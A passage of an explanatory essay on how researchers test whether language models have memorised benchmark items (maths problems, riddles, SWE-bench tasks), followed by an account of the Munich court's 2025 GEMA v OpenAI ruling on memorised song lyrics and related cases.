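Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement, but a model can also infer the format from the dataset's name. The second sentence in a WNLI pair typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that has learned this pattern could produce the right sentence without having seen the item. The prompts also differed in more than the name, since only one asked for an exact match.

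Their more accurate method had GPT-4 compare each completion with the original, and counted a portion as contaminated after one exact match or two near matches. The method agreed with human experts in 27 of 28 cases. But the experts applied the same rule, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 can spot a match without showing that a match proves contamination. All seven datasets were also older than the models, so the study could not measure false positives.

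### A newer maths test as the control

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added newer problems. They were investigating why Qwen2.5 models improved on the MATH-500 benchmark even when their training rewarded answers at random, and suspected that the models had already seen the benchmark's 500 problems.

Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem as plain text and continued it using greedy decoding. The continuations were scored by exact match with the rest of the problem and by ROUGE-L. For example, one prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued the same opening with a different question about divisors.

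The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly.

| Benchmark and model | First 40% given | First 60% given | First 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 21.2 | 40.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
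| LiveMathBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 5 |

This version of LiveMathBench has 100 problems and dates from May 2025, after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete maths problems just because their wording is predictable, it should have completed some of these too. Llama provides a second check, because it rarely completed the MATH-500 problems when given the same openings.

LiveMathBench's problems may be longer or less conventionally worded than those in MATH-500, so the two benchmarks are not perfectly matched. A completion rate near zero also doesn't show that a benchmark is new to a model, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, an older benchmark, when given the first 60% of each problem.

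### How many words are left to guess

A short ending is much easier to guess than a long one. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured this on seven openly available models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely reproduced the ending of a MATH-500 problem 31.5% of the time when eight or fewer words remained, and 5.5% of the time when 25 or more remained. The MinervaMath endings were about twice as long as the MATH-500 ones, which may partly explain why models so rarely complete them.

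Anand also used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school competition, as controls. No model produced an exact match when given the first 40% or 60% of a problem. When given the first 80%, the models together completed 8.6%. Three of the seven models might have seen the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2% for the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model tested. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete after the first 80%.

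Wu and colleagues' 80% column therefore includes some guesses, but guessing can't explain their main result. By Anand's count, 36% of MATH-500 problems have eight words or fewer left after the first 60%. Even if Qwen2.5-Math-7B guessed all of those endings, it still reproduced longer endings exactly for at least 18.6% of the benchmark.

Anand then counted a close match only if models from other families typically did badly on the same problem. This check cut the share of suspicious problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family, at most 1.6% of problems remained suspicious. The check removes endings that any model could guess, but also problems that every family has memorised, so it probably undercounts contamination in the best-known questions.

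### Recalling the question and knowing the answer

Wu and colleagues also checked whether a model's continuation contained the correct answer. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% with the whole problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% correctly from the same partial problems.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because this base version of Llama answered only 1.6% of the problems correctly even with the full text. The post-trained version is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. LiveMathBench is also a weak control, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered only 7% of the full problems in it.

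A correct answer to a shortened problem doesn't show that the model had memorised the answer, because it may have filled in the missing words and then solved the problem. A model can also complete a problem's text but fail to answer it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same model completed 17 from the first 80% of the text but answered only four correctly when given the full text.

The training experiments give some evidence that the model had memorized the answers too. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced steady gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. The arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that the answers were memorized.

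### Riddles with the trick removed

A tester can separate recall from reasoning more directly by changing a familiar question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

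Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the original and altered riddles without extended reasoning. They got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

To test whether the models had memorised the originals, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked for an exact continuation. They chose 40% after a pilot showed that the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and that after 60% little remained except a stock question such as "How is that possible?"

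#### Scoring with ROUGE-L

The researchers scored each continuation with ROUGE-L. If the longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed, has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then:

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

This is the F1 score again, with precision L/m and recall L/n. A score of 0.8 or more counted as near-verbatim.

The cowboy riddle has 20 words. The model receives the first eight and must supply the other twelve: "stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible?" If it writes "stayed for three days and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible?", ten of its 13 words match in order, so the answer scores 20/25 = 0.80 and just passes. In other versions of the riddle the cowboy stays three days, so a model could pass by reciting one of those. An invented twelve-word ending that matched only the closing question would score 8/24, or 0.33.

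Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 13 of the 30 riddles near-verbatim. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B completed three each, and Qwen3.5 397B completed one. All nine models completed a famous riddle whose answer is an echo. Fascendini and colleagues argue that only retrieval can produce such completions. That is probably true of the longer riddles, but the study included no newly written riddles to show how often a model would pass by guessing.

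#### What the correlations show

Models that completed more riddles also solved more of the originals. The Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures was 0.88 (p = 0.002), where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that recall caused the success. Larger models tend to memorise more text and also to reason better, so the two rankings would agree even if no model retrieved an answer. The nine models are also not fully independent, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each made two of them. Nine models are too few to separate the effect of memory from those of size and general ability.

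The analysis of individual riddles, which tests whether a model does better on the riddles it recalls well, is much more informative. It adjusts for differences in model strength and riddle difficulty. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ROUGE-L score multiplied the odds of solving the original riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. Starting from the average scores, that would raise success on an original riddle from 85% to about 89% and lower success on an altered one from 51% to about 44%.

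General ability should help with both versions, so it can't easily explain effects in opposite directions. Most likely, a model recognises the riddle and gives the answer that usually follows it. But recall doesn't make this error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles by this measure, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude 34.6%.

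### Naming the faulty file from a bug report

Programming benchmarks allow a different test, in which the model is given a bug report and must recall a label. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from 12 Python projects, and a model must change the project's code to fix each bug. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers checked for clarity and fairness.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. This is a classification test in which each file is a possible label, and the projects behind SWE-bench Verified have more than 760 Python files on average. The models had to produce the file's path without seeing a list of the files.

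Some reports give the answer away. For example, one about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, includes a line of code that names the folder containing the faulty file. Liang and colleagues therefore also scored the models on only the reports without file paths or import statements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's o3, the best model on SWE-bench Verified, and the average of the charted scores for all ten models.

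| Source of the bug reports | o3, all reports | o3, no paths | Ten models, all reports | Ten models, no paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 67 | 59 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 63 | 64 | 57 |
| Newer reports, same projects | 59 | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 47 | 50 | 37 |

The best score on unfamiliar projects is 53% in the paper's abstract but 56% in its chart, where Claude Opus 4 scores highest. These projects are unfamiliar only in the sense that they are not in SWE-bench. They include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which models have almost certainly seen in training.

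Liang and colleagues conclude that models know both the individual tasks and the 12 SWE-bench projects unusually well. The figures support the first claim better than the second, because the ten models did no better on average on newer reports from those projects than on reports from other popular projects.

Models may score slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench just because its reports are clearer. The drop from the rest of SWE-bench to the newer reports is better evidence that the models had seen individual tasks. But this drop could also occur because projects reorganise their files over time, and a model that knew only the old layout would name the wrong file for a new bug.

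#### Recalling the fix itself

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes models reproducing a fix, which is more direct evidence of recall than naming a file. Given a task's ID and part of a sentence about a missing username, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change, including a check for a missing password that was not in the prompt. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced that task's code change and details from its report.

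To find fixes the models had memorised, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's solution and let it try different prompts on the models over 15 turns. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the solution. The examples show that the models had memorised some fixes, but not what share of the benchmark was affected.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated that share by revealing each report piece by piece, from general to specific, to four newer models. Human experts judged whether each answer contained task-specific details missing from the prompt. They found such details for more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with every model, and parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is the safer estimate, because the 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have worked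 out rather than recalled.

They then disguised the code, much as Fascendini and colleagues had altered the riddles. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the bug, without changing how the program behaved. The models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

On tasks from after the models' release, the same changes did not lower success rates, so they don't seem to have made the tasks themselves harder. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that familiarity had helped the models on the older tasks. Familiarity with the projects may have helped as well as familiarity with the tasks, and an experienced programmer would also work more slowly after someone renamed everything.

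### When a model can't finish the question

A failed completion is weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B before and after post-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base model completed 43.6% of the problems and the post-trained model completed 7.4%. Both answered 74.0% correctly when given the whole problem. A tester with access only to the post-trained model would have missed most of the evidence of contamination.

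Further training on another model's outputs may make it even harder to detect that a model has seen the test problems. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B this way from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Anand found that it completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6% reported by Wu and colleagues for the original. The new model may still benefit from having seen the problems, or the training may have erased that benefit too.

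Refusals also don't show whether a model has memorised a question. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, asked three recent models to complete its longer questions from the first 35% of the text and the accompanying image. In one condition, the models also received the exam's name and year. They mostly refused or continued inaccurately, and the extra information didn't clearly help. The paper reasonably concludes that there is no strong evidence that memorised questions explain the models' scores.

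The test can also fail when a model was trained on a reworded problem and its solution, because the model may know the answer without being able to recite the benchmark's wording. Qwen3.5 397B produced close paraphrases of many riddles but only one near-verbatim copy, and still solved about three quarters of the originals. A translated copy would be even harder to detect. A model that had seen a MATH-500 problem only in Chinese would have no English text to recite, but it might still use the solution when answering in English.

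Finally, a model can learn an answer without seeing the question. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had introduced the setting around version 4.1. OpenAI traced this knowledge to the published release notes. A model that had read only those notes would fail to complete the bug report from its opening words but could still pass the task.

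Newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty can reveal some of this hidden contamination. If a model does much worse on them, memorisation probably raised its score on the old ones, whether it had memorised the exact wording, a paraphrase, a translation or only the answers.

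## Song lyrics asked for by title: the Munich case against OpenAI

In November 2025, a German court relied on a recall test to decide whether OpenAI's models contained copyrighted song lyrics. Lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine songs by title, and its answers included long passages of the actual lyrics. The court concluded that the models had memorised all nine lyrics and that memorising them counted as copying.

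The evidence for memorisation is strong for most of the songs, because a title reveals almost none of the words that follow. It is weakest for the song whose exact match was only 15 words long.

### The songs and the prompts

The claimant, GEMA, is a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued OpenAI's Irish and American companies in the Munich I Regional Court, or Landgericht (LG) München I. The judgment of 11 November, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), covers these songs:

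- "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach
- "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer
- "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer
- "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey
- "Junge" by Jan Vetter
- "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski

GEMA's lawyers typed plain questions in German. They gave a song's title and asked what the lyrics were, who wrote them, or what the chorus was. Sometimes they then asked for the first and second verses. In another set of chats, they asked for the guitar chords and then the lyrics.

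The lawyers used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and custom agents built on GPT-4o. The agents' instructions described an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. The lawyers had turned off web search in the agents, and the court recorded that the chatbot did not look anything up online. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained the models on all nine lyrics.

### What ChatGPT returned

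For five of the songs, the answers contained so much of the original that the court had no doubt. These were "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist".

The answers for the other four songs mixed real lyrics with invented ones. ChatGPT gave the chorus of "36 Grad" word for word, but made up a first verse when the lawyers asked for it. It correctly gave the first four lines of "Männer" and the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken", but both answers also contained invented text. For "Es schneit", it repeated the correct chorus three times, spelled one word three different ways, and invented the verses.

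It also wrongly credited "36 Grad" and "Junge" to the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, instead of to the lyricists.

In three of these four songs, the correct text included the chorus. This is probably because the chorus appears several times in a full copy of the lyrics and people quote it more often than the verses, so it would have appeared more often in the training data.

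### OpenAI's arguments

OpenAI argued that its models don't store copies of any song. It said that training adjusts a model's parameters to reflect patterns across the whole training set, and that nobody can point to a set of parameters that represents one lyric. In its account, the probability of a particular run of words doesn't exist in the model until the model calculates it in response to a user's prompt. OpenAI therefore held that "memorisation" only means that some prompts lead to outputs that match training text.

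The argument is strongest for a pocket calculator, which gives 56 for 7 × 8 but doesn't contain a list of products.

OpenAI also argued that the user's prompt determines the output. To show how, it gave ChatGPT a riddle with 13 questions, each with a one-word answer. One answer was the product of six times six, and another was the German word for an electric device whose blades move air. Together, the answers combined lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

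Finally, OpenAI objected to how GEMA had run the test. It said that the lawyers had tried their prompts several times, that the "lyrics expert" instructions had steered the models away from their neutral behavior, and that almost all the answers were hallucinations, not faithful reproductions.

### How the court reasoned from the answers to the model

The court reasoned that comparing known training data with the output can prove memorisation if the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. GEMA's prompts were too simple to account for the lyrics in the output, and the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence. The court cited several computer science papers in support, including the one by Cooper and Grimmelmann.

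The court thought the riddle actually helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed 13 carefully chosen clues to steer the model to 13 words, while GEMA's lawyers had given little more than a title.

This answers the argument about prompts well. The riddle is a false positive of the same kind as "Repeat after me", and it doesn't explain a match with text that the prompt could not have supplied.

The calculator comparison fails for a similar reason. A calculator can multiply any two numbers using a few general rules, but no general rule of German lets a model work out the first verse of "Über den Wolken" from its title. With web search off, those words could have come only from the prompt, the model's weights or luck.

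OpenAI also told the court that nobody can yet make a trained model unlearn a specific text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lyrics come mainly from the user's prompt.

### How well the test rules out luck

The evidence is stronger the more words the model had to supply. The table counts the words in the passages that the court found to be reproduced word for word, then leaves out repetitions of the title. For illustration, the last column assumes that a model that had never seen the song would guess each remaining word correctly half the time, which is generous.

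| Song | Matching words | Without the title | Chance of guessing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Über den Wolken" | 74 | 71 | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ |
| "Es schneit" | 34 | 26 | 1 in 67 million |
| "36 Grad" | 25 | 21 | 1 in 2 million |
| "Männer" | 15 | 11 | 1 in 2,048 |

Luck can't explain the match for "Über den Wolken". The figure for "Es schneit" probably overstates the evidence, because the chorus repeats several short phrases and a model could guess the second occurrence from the first.

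"Männer" is the doubtful case, because all four matching lines begin with the title and the match is well short of the 50 tokens that extraction researchers usually require. Under the same assumption, a lawyer who tried 100 times would have about a 5% chance of getting the four lines by luck at least once. OpenAI's complaint about repeated attempts therefore has some force for "Männer", but almost none for the longer passages.

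GEMA submitted further outputs for all nine songs. If the models produced the same four lines of "Männer" each time, chance would be a very poor explanation, but the court didn't describe these outputs song by song. It also gave no success rates, so the case shows that the models could recite the passages but not how often an ordinary user would see them.

The "lyrics expert" instructions are a smaller problem than OpenAI suggested, because they contained no lyrics and so couldn't have supplied the words. They may have made the models more likely to recite, but that only helps a tester find text that is already in the models. They may also have led to more invented verses, since they described the models as knowing every song.

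Web search had to be switched off. Otherwise, ChatGPT could have copied the words from a lyrics site, and even a perfect answer would not have been evidence that the lyrics were stored in its weights.

### What a control song would have added

The court doesn't mention any control songs in its reasoning on memorisation. The lawyers could have asked the same agents for German songs released after the models' training ended, to see how long a match can be without memorisation.

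Controls would make little difference for "Über den Wolken", but they could settle the question for "Männer". The best controls would be new songs in which line after line also starts with the title. The 15-word match for "Männer" would be convincing if ChatGPT never got more than five or six words in a row right on those songs, but weak evidence if it sometimes got a dozen.

To decide whether the outputs infringed copyright, the court asked whether at least one original element of each lyric was recognisable, a much looser standard than most recall research uses. Under D'Souza and Mimno's 30% rule for whole poems, an answer with four correct lines of "Männer" and the rest invented would very likely fail. Controls would also have tested the court's standard by showing how often a judge would recognise a new song in lyrics that a model had made up from its title.

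The invented verses are a rough substitute for a control. When ChatGPT had to supply the first verse of "36 Grad", it made up different lyrics, even though the correct chorus was already in the conversation. This suggests that the models don't get lyrics right just by guessing. But verses are usually less repetitive than choruses, so they are harder to guess.

Token probabilities could also have helped, since they should usually be close to 1 for recited lines and lower for invented ones. The court noted that OpenAI's programming interface can return these probabilities, and that researchers use such measures when they don't know the training data.

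Repeating the test on a newer model might not settle the matter, because OpenAI now instructs its models to refuse such requests.

### From recall to storage

The court did not decide how memorisation works. For the court, it was enough that the lyrics could be reproduced from the model, whether people call this storing, copying or reflecting patterns. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the original sound, and to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered.

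On this point the two sides disagreed more about terms than facts. A model can hold a song as statistical patterns and still have memorised it verbatim. Recall tests cannot settle the legal question of whether that also makes the model a copy. Förster (2026), a law professor, notes that some legal scholars agree with the court. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the copyright blog TechnoLlama, objects to describing memorisation as "storage".

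The court wrote that the models had taken in the lyrics "vollständig", or completely, but for four songs the answers show only that the models had memorised parts. The missing verses may be false negatives, and a better cue, such as a verse's first line, might have brought them out. The outcome didn't depend on complete memorisation, because the order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in whole or in part.

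The court also said that a copy can exist even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. This reasoning could extend to text that a model has memorised but would almost never produce, like much of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. The court didn't have to decide such a case, because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

The court held OpenAI liable for the outputs because the lawyers' simple questions had not dictated the content. It accepted that OpenAI might not be liable if a user provoked the output, as OpenAI itself had done with its riddle.

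### The English ruling on an image model

A week before the Munich judgment, the English High Court reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that training on photographs had shaped the model's weights, but that the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs and so were not an "infringing copy".

The two courts had very different evidence. During the trial, Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs, so the English judge didn't have to decide what a recognisable output would prove. In Munich, the outputs were the main evidence that the models contained the lyrics.

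The English ruling starts from the premise that the model held no copies, so it did not find that recall fails to prove storage. A successful recall test would challenge that premise. Such a test would be harder to score for images, because a generated picture can resemble a photograph in composition, subject or style without any equivalent of a word-for-word match.

### The appeal and the Suno ruling

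In July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, a company whose AI model generates songs. The order in LG München I (2026) covers musical works, whereas the OpenAI case was only about lyrics. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, lists the six songs, including "Atemlos", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5".

The court reasoned similarly, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance. It held that the model copies the songs because the originals can be extracted from it, and again drew the comparison with JPEG and MP3 files. The Freelance says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

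Neither Munich ruling was final at the end of July 2026. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the OpenAI case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and laut.de reported on 31 July that the appeal was still under way. The higher court could accept that the models had memorised the lyrics and still decide that a memorised text is not legally a copy.
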